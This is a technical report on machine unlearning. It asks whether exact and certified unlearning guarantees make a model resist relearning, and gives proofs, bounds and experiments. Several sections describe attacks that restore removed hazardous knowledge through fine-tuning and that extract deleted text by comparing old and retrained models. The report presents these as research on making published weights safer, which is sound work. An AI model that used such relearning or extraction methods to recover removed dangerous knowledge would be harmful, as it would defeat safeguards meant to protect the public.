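# Do exact and certified unlearning guarantees imply resistance to relearning?

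## Two standards for saying that a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen data from a model after training. It was first used to protect privacy. When a person withdraws consent, the hospital or company that used their records has to remove them from its models as well as its files. Developers of large language models later adopted unlearning to keep published models from helping people build, for example, biological weapons. For privacy, it is enough that the model looks like one that never had the records, but preventing weapons misuse depends on whether somebody can put the knowledge back.

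### Training, and what retraining would give

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them over many steps. Each step draws a small batch of examples, computes how far the network's outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists several sources of chance in this process, including the random draw of the batches, their changing order and the uneven timing of processors that work in parallel. Two runs of the same program on the same data therefore end with different weights, so the theory treats training as drawing a model from a probability distribution. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of a finished model, usually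 on a smaller and more specialised set of data.

When part of the training data must be removed, the examples to be removed form the forget set and the rest form the retain set. A developer can discard the old model and run the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone. The result is called the retrained model, and the forget set cannot affect it because it was never used in the computation. However, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) write in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that training a modern model takes weeks and resources worth millions, and deletion requests keep coming. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with a request that UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, emailed to researchers after some participants withdrew and no longer wanted anyone to use their data. By then researchers had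 trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete more than the raw data. Sekhari and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission order that made a company delete the models and algorithms it had derived from former users' data.

### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning is any procedure whose output has the same probability distribution as the retrained model. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues gave the first such definition for randomized training. It requires that, for every dataset and every record in it, deleting the record from the trained model gives the same distribution of models as training without that record. Bourtoule and colleagues set the same requirement later that year. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) applies the definition to a whole forget set, and *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal,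 2026) still describes the task as coming close to retraining from scratch.

Because the definition of exact unlearning concerns distributions, the assurance has to come from the procedure, not from inspecting one set of weights. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, training on the same data can produce models with different weights. Different datasets can also produce identical weights.

Bourtoule and colleagues' own procedure is the standard example. The developer splits the training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models, which then vote on the answer. When a deletion request comes in, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the record. To save further time, the developer feeds in each shard a slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each new slice, so that retraining can resume from the last save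 made before the record was used. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the procedure handled eight requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained model recovered a good part of the loss.

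The retrained model for this scheme is also a set of voting models, since "the same procedure" includes the sharding. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) nevertheless called the criterion behind sharding weak because it requires only that retraining could have produced the model. That fits some of the informal wording of Bourtoule and colleagues, but their formal definition requires identical distributions. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) settles the point for practical purposes by showing that sharded retraining is exact as long as people choose their deletions without regard to the published models. Ginart and colleagues had already shown how exactness can fail without that condition, using a clustering method that also divides up its data. Someone who can see which records are grouped together could keep deleting from one group until the group sizes no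 longer match those of a fresh random split.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning replaces equality with closeness, within limits that a proof states. Write U for the model that the unlearning procedure produces and R for a reference model that never used the forget set. The procedure is certified at the level (ε, δ), epsilon and delta, if for every set T of possible models

Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

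and the same inequality holds with U and R exchanged.

The set T can stand for any testable property. For example, T could contain all the models that score one particular patient's record as very familiar. If the reference model falls in T in 1 per cent of runs, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 the unlearned model can do so in at most about 1.106 per cent, because e^0.1 is roughly 1.105. So ε limits the factor by which the probability of any outcome can change. δ adds a small allowance, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, explain as an upper bound on the probability that the ε limit fails. If ε and δ are both zero, U and R have the same distribution. If ε is 5, the permitted factor is about 148, and the certificate guarantees very little.

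Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was used in training, so closeness is not a sufficient standard. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example switches on one input feature that no other example uses. Weight seven is then exactly zero if example seven was absent from training, and nonzero if it was present. If an approximate deletion shrinks that weight to 0.001, anyone who looks at it can still tell that example seven was there.

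Certified methods deal with such residues by adding noise. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*. One correction step moves the weights towards those that retraining would have produced, a proof bounds the remaining distance by Δ, and the developer then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is almost ten times Δ. The advantage over retraining is speed, and Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) say in *Hard to Forget* that the update of Guo and colleagues is three orders of magnitude faster.

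Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. They worked with deterministic algorithms, where the model after deletion must be identical to the model trained without the record. The probabilistic version took its form from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a published result. In an appendix, Ginart and colleagues sketched an approximate form that bounded the probabilities in one direction only. They noted that the deletion procedure might never produce some models that retraining can produce, so an observer who saw one of those models would know it had been retrained. Guo and colleagues bounded the probabilities in both directions. Neel and colleagues extended the guarantee to long sequences of additions and deletions, and distinguished the published model from the records and intermediate results that the developer keeps. In their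 weaker version, only the published model has to satisfy the inequality.

Sekhari and colleagues then changed the reference. They compare the unlearned model with the output of the same unlearning procedure when it is given a model trained on the retain set and nothing to delete. With this reference, the original training does not have to include noise. If the unlearning procedure adds noise, R is the retrained model with noise added. Basaran and colleagues also use this version, so it is worth checking which reference a given certificate uses.

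All of this work aimed to protect the privacy of individual records. Guo and colleagues wanted to defeat membership inference, in which an outsider tries to work out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. If the model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the record, the outsider can't do much better than guess. Ginart and colleagues observe that retraining from scratch always counts as a valid deletion, even for an algorithm that outputs its entire dataset in plain text. The definition doesn't limit what the retrained model contains or what it could quickly learn.

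### Knowledge that nobody can bring back

That gap hardly matters for a patient's deletion request, but it matters a great deal when a developer publishes a language model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model on their own machines and the developer cannot stop them. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace how the aim of unlearning widened with generative AI, from removing the influence of particular training data to controlling what a model can produce. The new targets are often knowledge, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, that no single document contains and that a model may also work out from the remaining data.

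Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from this concern, citing knowledge of cyber-attacks, bioweapons and how to manipulate people. In their test, an attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then measures its accuracy on other removed facts that can't be inferred from the first set. Against the unlearning methods of the time, this recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, the first phase of a language model's training. The attacker had not supplied those facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

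Relearning means restoring removed knowledge or performance by training the unlearned model further. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with a classifier of points on a plane that has only 145 weights. After they made it unlearn two groups of points and retrained it on one, its accuracy on the other recovered from 2 per cent to 93. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for language models, finds that fine-tuning on harmless text only loosely related to the removed material can accidentally undo some of the unlearning, and that it undoes more when the text overlaps with the data used for unlearning.

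Work of this kind has led to a different standard of success, which can be called unrecoverability. A model meets it if an adversary who has the weights, some data and a training budget cannot restore the knowledge. The standard is meaningful only once each of these terms is specified. The data might be the forget set, part of it, or unrelated text. The budget might be a number of steps or a sum of money. "Restore" needs a threshold, such as the model's accuracy before unlearning.

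### The relative and the absolute standard

Even with those values fixed, unrecoverability can be judged by a relative or an absolute standard. Under the relative standard, relearning must be no easier for the unlearned model than for the retrained model. Under the absolute standard, relearning must fail or exceed a stated budget, regardless of how easily a retrained model would relearn.

Suppose a developer removes a topic from a model, and an adversary then fine-tunes the model on a textbook about that topic. After 100 steps, the model answers questions on the topic as well as it did before the removal. A retrained model also needs 100 steps with the same textbook, so the unlearned model meets the relative standard because it gives the adversary no head start. If the developer required relearning to take at least 1,000 steps, both models fail the absolute standard. An unlearned model can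 also meet the absolute standard but fail the relative one. If it needs 2,000 steps, it satisfies the 1,000-step requirement, but if the retrained model needs 5,000, the unlearned model's weights probably still contain some information about the topic.

Researchers use both standards, often without saying which. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) implicitly uses the relative standard when it contrasts an unlearned model, which tends to recover the forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data, with a retrained model, which ideally does not. *UNO* (2025) measures how much the number of generated pictures from the forgotten class rises after 50 steps of relearning, and compares this with the rise in a retrained image generator. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*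 (2026) makes a similar comparison and reports that a retrained language model resisted relearning better than any of the unlearned ones when fine-tuned on the forget set.

The absolute standard is the natural one for people who worry about open weights. A company deciding whether to publish its weights would not be much reassured to learn that a retrained model would have been just as easy to misuse. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning on the test's questions, except those held back for scoring. None of the methods prevented relearning once the experimenters had tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step). The absolute standard does not require comparison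 with a retrained model, and the experiment did not include one.

Whether an exact or certified unlearning guarantee meets the relative standard depends largely on whether the guarantee survives further training. That is a matter for proof, so this report starts with the mathematical results, then covers the weaker certificates and the kinds of model for which anyone has proved them. Whether a guarantee meets the absolute standard depends on how fast a retrained model relearns, which only experiments can establish. The report covers these next, starting with what models infer from retained data. It then covers tests that use retrained models as the control, first with image classifiers and then with small language models, followed by large language models whose developers left a topic out of pretraining. It ends with attempts to guarantee directly how hard relearning is.

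## Proofs about guarantees on the distribution of weights

Fine-tuning a model's released weights is a form of post-processing, the term in differential privacy for any computation on a released result. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, list immunity to post-processing among the basic properties of differential privacy. Exact and certified unlearning guarantees have the same immunity when they concern the distribution of the weights. If ε and δ are small, relearning can therefore be only slightly easier or harder for the unlearned model than for the reference model.

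### Why the guarantee survives fine-tuning

As before, U is the unlearned model and R is the reference model, which was produced without the forget set. F is the adversary's relearning procedure, with everything about it fixed in advance, including the texts, their order, the learning rate, the number of steps and the final test. Suppose for now that F is deterministic, so the same starting weights always lead to the same finished model. Let G be the set of finished models that count as a success, such as all those that answer at least 60 per cent of the questions on the removed topic. The proof has four steps.

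1. Let T be the set of all starting weights from which F leads to a model in G.
2. F succeeds on a model exactly when the model's weights lie in T, so Pr[F(U) ∈ G] = Pr[U ∈ T] and Pr[F(R) ∈ G] = Pr[R ∈ T].
3. The certificate holds for every set of models, including T, so Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ.
4. Putting the equalities from step 2 into step 3 gives Pr[F(U) ∈ G] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(R) ∈ G] + δ.

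Swapping U and R in step 3 gives the reverse inequality. Under exact unlearning, ε and δ are zero, so relearning has the same chance of success on both models. The proof only requires that T exists, although nobody could describe T for a network with billions of weights.

In practice, the adversary usually draws the fine-tuning batches at random. For any fixed sequence of draws, F is deterministic, so the four steps apply with the same ε and δ. The inequality therefore also holds on average over all sequences, as long as the draws are independent of the developer's training and unlearning.

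The adversary can fine-tune on the whole forget set. This will usually make relearning easier, but for R as well as for U, and the inequality compares the two. F can use both the dataset and the forget set because they are the same for U and R. In differential privacy the two cases differ in their data, so the lemma in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* allows only post-processing that does not depend on the private data. F can also include many attempts, such as trying fifty learning rates and keeping the best result. Repeated attempts on one released model do not weaken the certificate, but p, the chance of success on the reference model, must then cover all the attempts together. Apart from the released model, F cannot use anything that came out of the developer's training run, such as the model before unlearning.

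Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, state the general result for any function of the model, deterministic or random, and mention relearning time as one quantity that people compare in this way. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) had already proved a version of it in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They reasoned that a developer can't know which function of the weights an attacker will compute, so they looked for a limit that holds for every function. They measured the closeness of two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and showed that no function of the weights can increase it. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, if the divergence is K, the probability of any outcome differs by at most √(K/2) between the two distributions. If K is 0.02, the probability of successful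 relearning can differ by at most 10 percentage points. In one illustration, Golatkar and colleagues report a remaining divergence of less than 1 nat (the unit of this measure). At 1 nat the limit is 71 points, which is too loose to be much use.

Developers can use the same result to repair a model. In *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) study networks of devices that train a model together without a central server. After unlearning, they fine-tune the model for one round on the retained data to restore its accuracy, and prove that the certificate still holds.

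### Limits on the chance of success and the number of steps

Write p for the chance that relearning succeeds on the reference model and q for the chance that it succeeds on the certified model. The proof gives an upper limit on q directly. Applying the same inequality to failure, which has probability 1 − p on the reference model, gives a lower limit:

q ≤ e^ε · p + δ

q ≥ 1 − e^ε · (1 − p) − δ

If ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, then e^ε is about 2.72. If relearning succeeds on the reference model in 10 per cent of runs, it succeeds on the certified model in at most about 27 per cent. The same bound applies to failures, so if relearning succeeds on the reference model in 90 per cent of runs, it succeeds on the certified model in at least about 73 per cent.

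Both limits come from the same half of the definition, the half that bounds U by R. They therefore also hold for one-sided certificates such as the one in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, which does not bound R by U. The reason given there is that nobody should object if an observer becomes more confident that the developer really did retrain. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) adds that, as far as its authors know, every actual unlearning algorithm satisfies the two-sided version anyway. The second half gives two more limits, q ≥ e^(−ε) · (p − δ) and q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p − δ), which are often tighter when p is near the middle. With all four limits and δ = 0.00001, the possible values of q are:

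| Success on the reference model (p) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0–11.1% | 3.7–27.2% | 0.07–99.4% |
| 50% | 45.2–54.8% | 18.4–81.6% | 0.3–99.7% |
| 90% | 88.9–91.0% | 72.8–96.3% | 0.6–99.9% |

An adversary would need many runs to tell the models apart at ε = 0.1, but a certificate with ε = 5 rules out almost no outcomes.

The number of steps works the same way. Let N be the first training step at which the model passes the adversary's test, and suppose the adversary gives up after K steps, in which case N counts as K. "N is at most 100" is a property of the starting weights and the random draws, so the limits on q apply to it. They also apply to "N is more than 100", and likewise for every other number. The average of N is the sum of the probabilities that N exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to K − 1. Applying the certificate to each term gives

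average N for U ≤ e^ε · (average N for R) + δK

average N for U ≥ e^(−ε) · (average N for R − δK)

Suppose the reference model needs 100 steps on average, the adversary gives up after 10,000, and δ is again 0.00001. At ε = 0.1 the certified model needs between 90 and 111 steps on average. At ε = 1 it needs between 37 and 272.

These probabilities and averages are over repeated training and unlearning, but a developer publishes only one model. A procedure that retrains from scratch in nearly every run, but publishes the original model unchanged in one run out of 100,000, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. In that one run the adversary has nothing to relearn, so δ has to be very small. Hsu and colleagues also analyze single draws and give a probability of 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) that the likelihood ratio for an attack's result on a particular model falls outside the square of the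 certified factor. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this probability is about 0.00003.

Hsu and colleagues argue that certificates leave a gap. They searched for slightly altered versions of forgotten images that the unlearned model still classifies correctly and a retrained model does not. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found them for more than 7 per cent of the forgotten images. The search is a useful test of methods that have no certificate, but it is less of a problem for certified methods, because searching for an altered image is itself post-processing and the same limits apply to it. An exactly unlearned model and a retrained one can also disagree, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues write, because two models drawn from the same distribution can differ. Even two models retrained with different random starts will disagree on some altered images, so part of the disagreement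 may have nothing to do with the forget set.

### Why a certificate rules out extra resistance

So for small ε, a certificate on the weights guarantees the relative standard, but not the absolute standard, because p can be anything. Suppose a retrained model learns a topic from a textbook within 100 steps in 99 per cent of runs. A certified model with ε = 1 must then do so in at least 97 per cent of runs. This is consistent with the certificate, which only covers what the forget set contributed. Golatkar and colleagues build this limit into their definition, which counts only the information that goes beyond what the retained data already imply. For example, somebody who has a collection of face photographs can guess that a deleted photograph also showed two eyes, so that information doesn't count.

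The lower limit also means that the more a method resists relearning compared with retraining, the weaker its certificate has to be. A developer who worries about misuse would like a model that is much harder to relearn than a retrained one. But if relearning succeeds in 99 per cent of runs on the retrained model and in only 5 per cent on the developer's model, failure is about 95 times as likely on the developer's model, so any certificate that compares the two needs an ε of at least 4.55. The definition forbids differences that would let an outsider fine-tune the model, see that it resists, and conclude that the developer had not simply retrained.

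*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) criticises the definition on related grounds. If a developer answers every deletion request by publishing the same untrained network, that network can contain nothing about the deleted record. The procedure still doesn't meet the definition, because anyone can tell an untrained network from a retrained model. The example is deliberately useless, but it shows that removing all information about the forget set is a different requirement from being indistinguishable from retraining. Methods designed to slow relearning don't automatically meet either requirement, and a later section discusses them.

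The conflict depends on the choice of R. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) and Sekhari and colleagues both define R as a retrained model after the same unlearning procedure. If that procedure adds a defence against fine-tuning to any model it receives, R has the defence too, and the certificate can hold with a small ε even though both models resist relearning. The resistance then comes from the defence, which still has to be shown to work. Resistance could also come from damage, because a heavily damaged model may be slow to learn anything, including the removed topic. The 2026 paper points out that its guarantee certifies indistinguishability but not usefulness, and Golatkar and colleagues note that enough noise removes all information about the forget set and makes the model useless.

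So the absolute standard requires measuring p on the actual reference model. Normally that means retraining, which certified methods exist to avoid. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a scheme that might make retraining unnecessary. It stores extra information during training and later uses it to predict what any chosen measurement would have been if a small set of examples had been left out. In principle, the measurement could be the model's score after a fixed course of fine-tuning. The accuracy proof assumes that the measurement does not change too sharply in response to small changes in the training data. Gunn checked this assumption in a minimal set of experiments with the model microgpt, and it is unclear whether it would hold for relearning on a large model, or for a topic spread over many documents.

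### Large ε and large forget sets

A forget set covering a whole topic is much larger than one patient's record. Guo and colleagues' original definition covers removing a single example, so a developer who removes many has to combine the guarantees for each one.

Post-processing explains how ε adds up over successive removals. Suppose a developer removes example A and then example B, each with ε = 0.1. After the first removal, the model is within 0.1 of one that never used A. The second removal is a further computation on that model, so its result is within 0.1 of what the second removal would have produced from a model that never used A. That hypothetical result is within 0.1 of a model that never used either example, so the total is ε = 0.2. Fifty removals give ε = 5, and the permitted factor rises from 1.105 for one removal to about 148.

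δ grows even faster, because each further comparison multiplies the allowance carried over from the others by e^ε. Starting from 0.00001 per removal, fifty removals at ε = 0.1 bring it to about 0.014. If relearning succeeds on the reference model in one run out of 1,000, the combined certificate allows success in about 16 per cent of runs on the unlearned model. For a topic spread over 10,000 documents, the ε for each document would have to be 0.0001 to keep the total at 1.

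These sums are upper bounds, so fifty removals may leak less, but the certificate no longer rules out that much leakage. A developer can plan for more removals by adding more noise. Guo and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of their method grows in proportion to the number of removals, so fifty removals need about fifty times the noise to keep the same ε. When a device deletes many examples at once, the method of Wu, Tao and colleagues needs noise that grows with the square of the number deleted, so deleting fifty examples takes 2,500 times as much noise as deleting one.

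Some certificates cover the whole forget set, so their ε can be used directly in the relearning limits. The definition in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) applies to any set of up to m examples. The paper defines the deletion capacity as the largest m for which the model's accuracy falls by no more than a stated amount. Readers of a claim that a model has "certified" unlearning of a topic should therefore check whether ε refers to one document or to the whole topic. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* warns that companies may adopt such guarantees with parameters so large that the guarantees mean very little, and recommends that every public description state the parameter values.

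### What the adversary sees and who chooses the deletions

The proof compares one released model with one reference model. It therefore assumes that the adversary has no other output of the training run, that no stored information about the forget set reaches later releases, and that nobody chose the deletions in response to earlier releases.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, define a game in which the adversary never sees the original model. A developer trains a model on a retain set and a forget set, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and a set of examples, and has to guess whether the examples all come from the forget set or all come from a test set of the same size that the developer never used. Tu and colleagues prove that, averaged over every way of dividing the data, no adversary does better than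 chance when the developer retrains from scratch. They also prove an upper limit on the adversary's advantage for certified removal. Chourasia and Shah also exclude attacks that compare models from before and after a deletion, because, they argue, the right to be forgotten does not cover what a company published before the request.

Stored information can reveal a deleted record even when each release meets its certificate. Many unlearning methods keep partial results from training so that later deletions run faster, and some of these may still carry traces of the record. Chourasia and Shah prove that, for every ε above zero, there is an algorithm that satisfies the guarantee at each release but eventually lets an adversary who sees enough later releases identify the deleted record. For example, a developer's software could store one bit about a deleted record and use it to raise the probability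 of one outcome of a random choice in each new release from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The ε for one release is about 0.05. Over 10,000 releases, that outcome will occur about 5,250 times instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. This algorithm was designed to fail, and no one publishes a language model 10,000 times, but the example shows that certifying each release separately does not limit what several releases reveal together. Chourasia and Shah propose requiring deletion methods that keep no such hidden state.

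As noted earlier, sharded retraining loses its exactness when deletion requests depend on a published model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* illustrates the failure with models that work like lookup tables. The training data contain each example twice and are split at random into three shards, with one model trained on each. The three models vote, and each predicts an example's label correctly only if the example was in its shard. The vote is therefore right when the two copies landed in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the examples. If someone then deletes exactly the examples that the vote gets right, every remaining example has both copies in one shard, and the vote is wrong on all of them. Retraining from scratch would shuffle the data again and bring accuracy back to about two thirds. This gap is too large for any useful certificate to hold.

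The paper's experiments on three image datasets showed a milder version of the same failure. The experimenters used each model's confidence on an image to guess which shard held it, deleted images from half of the shards, and could then distinguish the resulting models from a set retrained from scratch. Adding a modest amount of noise during training hid the difference. The paper also proves that differential privacy for the procedure's random choices restores the guarantee, but states that the constants are too weak for most realistic uses.

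This condition matters for removing dangerous knowledge, because a developer may well test a published model, find that it answers questions about a toxin, and delete the documents responsible. If the developer retrains from scratch with fresh random choices, the relearning theorem still holds, since the new model comes from the right distribution for the remaining data. The theorem is not guaranteed to hold if the developer uses sharded retraining and keeps the old division into shards.

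Even full retraining can reveal information about a deleted record if deletion requests depend on the published model. Chourasia and Shah give a toy example in which the "model" is the sum of the records. The records are either −2, −1 and 2, with a sum of −1, or −2, 1 and 2, with a sum of 1. Everyone whose number has the same sign as the published sum asks for deletion, which leaves only 2 in the first dataset and only −2 in the second. Anyone who knows this rule and sees the new sum can tell whether one of the deleted records was −1 or 1, even though the deletion was exact. The remaining data depend on the deleted record, and therefore so does the reference model. This is a serious problem for privacy, but it is less worrying for relearning, where the adversary wants a body of knowledge and would gain little from identifying one record.

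### Extracting removed text by comparing two models

In an experiment with language models, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when the adversary does have the old model. Their paper, *Breaking the Gold Standard*, was presented later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They fine-tuned two fairly small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on each of three text collections: BBC news articles, invented biographies of authors, and research papers on general biology. For exact unlearning, they went back to the pretrained weights and repeated the fine-tuning without a randomly chosen tenth of the data.

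The adversary in this experiment has both the old and new models, or at least their next-word probabilities, and knows how each removed passage begins. For the news and biology texts, this was the first half of a sentence, and for the biographies it was a question. Where the old model gives a word a much higher probability than the new one does, the removed data are a likely cause. The attack exaggerates these differences to reconstruct the rest of the passage. The table gives the share of removed passages that the attack reconstructed exactly.

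| Text and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Wu, Pang and colleagues also generated 1,000 fictional medical records and removed 100 of them. Given a patient's details, the attack using both the old and retrained models recovered 21 per cent of the removed records exactly. The old model alone yielded 14 per cent and the retrained model alone yielded none, so publishing the retrained model made the deleted records easier to extract.

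The experiment has several limits. The advantage over using the old model alone shrank as the first round of fine-tuning grew longer, because the old model then revealed more. The best attack setting also differed between Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. Wu, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary may have no access to the old model and may not have saved enough of its output. They repeated only the fine-tuning, so the result concerns small collections of text used late in training.

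Defences did not help much. Adding up to ten times as much unrelated text as the forget set to the second round of fine-tuning reduced extraction only slightly. Strong noise during training brought it down to about the level of the old model alone, but left the model barely better on the retained text than before any fine-tuning. The adversary extracted less after approximate unlearning. On the biographies, one method cut exact extraction from Phi-1.5 to 7.3 per cent, compared with 12.0 after exact unlearning. It also cut the model's score on the retained text from 0.567 to 0.240, so the protection seems to have come largely from damage to the model.

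These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits what an adversary can compute from the new model. From that model alone, an adversary could recover at most 1.3 per cent of the passages. But the attack also uses the old model, which was trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch would not stop it, because exact unlearning already does this and the attack still works. Certified updates could be more vulnerable. In the method of Guo and colleagues, the noise is added during the original training, and the removal step adds a correction computed from the deleted example. Anyone with both sets of weights could subtract one from the other to obtain that correction without noise. If a developer has already published weights that contain dangerous knowledge, an adversary who kept a copy does not need to relearn it, whatever the developer can prove about the next version.

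## Proofs about weaker certificates, and what certified algorithms cover

The post-processing theorem applies only to the quantity that a certificate describes. A certificate on the distribution of the weights extends to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the weights. Some unlearning methods guarantee only that the unlearned weights are close to the retrained ones, or that the unlearned and retrained models give the same outputs. In either case, further training can make the two models diverge.

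### Small distances between weights

Suppose the unlearned weights w lie within a small distance of the retrained weights v, and an adversary fine-tunes both models on the same batches. One step of gradient descent replaces w with w − η∇ℓ(w), where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the learning rate. The loss is smooth with constant L if moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. After one step, the gap between the models is at most

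‖w − v‖ + η‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(v)‖ ≤ (1 + ηL) · ‖w − v‖

If ηL is 0.01, each step can widen the gap by 1 per cent. These increases compound, so over 500 steps the gap can grow by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145.

If the loss is convex, meaning it never curves downwards in any direction, the gap cannot grow as long as η is at most 2/L. If the loss also curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ημ for small enough η. With ημ = 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the gap is left after 500 steps.

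The factor of 145 is a worst-case bound. The gap between the two models grows that much only if the loss curves downwards as sharply as L allows, along the line between them, at every step. A model with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)²/4 comes close to this bound. The loss has valleys at w = 1 and w = −1 and a hilltop at 0. If two models start at 0.001 and −0.001 and η = 0.01, the gap between them grows from 0.002 to about 0.29 after 500 steps. After 1,000 steps, one model is almost at 1 and the other almost at −1. If the removed knowledge corresponds to the valley at 1, fine-tuning restores it in only one of the models.

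This does not contradict the theorem, because these two starting points have no certificate. Anyone can tell them apart by the sign of the weight. To get a certificate, the developer has to add noise, as in the method of Basaran and colleagues described earlier. For a distance of 0.002, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.019. With this noise added, about 52 per cent of runs from one model reach the valley at 1, compared with about 48 per cent from the other. Fine-tuning magnifies the noise together with the gap, so it cannot make the two distributions easier to distinguish.

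The certificate is therefore only as good as the bound on the distance. Basaran and colleagues assume that the loss has a fixed minimum upward curvature everywhere. One term of their bound has the cube of this minimum in the denominator, so halving this minimum makes the term eight times larger. A neural network's loss has no such minimum. Mu and Klabjan proposed a method for non-convex losses, but the noise it needs grows exponentially with the smoothness constant, as expected from the compounding factor 1 + ηL.

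### Identical outputs from different weights

Two models can give the same output for every input and still relearn at very different speeds. Consider the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, which multiplies its input by two weights in turn. With weights (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), the product is 1, so both versions return x unchanged. Now fine-tune both to return 2 when x is 1, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so for a small learning rate the first step changes the product by approximately

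η · (2 − w₁w₂) · (w₁² + w₂²)

The sum of squares is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so the product at first moves about 50 times faster in the unbalanced model. With η = 0.001, the first step takes the product from 1 to about 1.002 in the balanced model and to about 1.1 in the unbalanced one. The unbalanced model reaches 1.9 after 22 steps, while the balanced model needs about 740, even though it speeds up as its weights grow.

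Larger networks have the same freedom. Many use units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 changes the gradients but not the network's outputs, so no test of outputs can detect it. A later section describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to match a reference model's outputs and then measured relearning. Another covers spectral reparameterization, which changes the weights in this way to slow fine-tuning.

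A guarantee about outputs is still useful against an adversary who can only query the model, because everything such an adversary computes is post-processing of the outputs. It is not enough against an adversary who can fine-tune the model. This includes customers of a company that hides its weights but sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company's software computes on the weights for them.

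Hsu and colleagues describe certifying unlearning through "readout functions". The developer picks a measurable quantity, such as accuracy on the forget set or relearning time, and compares its distribution for unlearned and retrained models. A certificate for relearning time would cover one attack with one budget, so a different learning rate or a larger set of texts would need its own certificate.

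### Disagreements between individual models

As explained earlier, a certificate on the weights also covers Hsu and colleagues' search for altered images. They use two propositions to argue that a gap remains, but both have problems.

Proposition 1, the result about single draws mentioned earlier, gives 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) as the probability that the likelihood ratio falls outside the square of the certified factor. The lemma behind it proves only that the probability is at most this large. For example, an exactly unlearned model also meets looser certificates for which the formula gives a probability above zero. But the two distributions are equal, so the ratio is always 1 and the actual probability is zero. The formula therefore cannot be used to prove that failures occur.

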